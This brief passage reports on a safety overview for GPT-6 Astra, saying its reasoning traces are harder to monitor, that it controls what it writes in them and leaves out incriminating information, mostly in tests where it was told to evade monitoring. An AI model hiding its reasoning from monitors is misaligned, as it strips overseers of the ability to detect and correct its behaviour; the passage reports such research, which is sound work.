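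OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) reports that the model's traces are harder to monitor than those of GPT-5.6 Sol, and that the model has more control over what it writes in them and includes less incriminating information. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. These findings concern what a trace leaves out and don't show whether its steps are valid.
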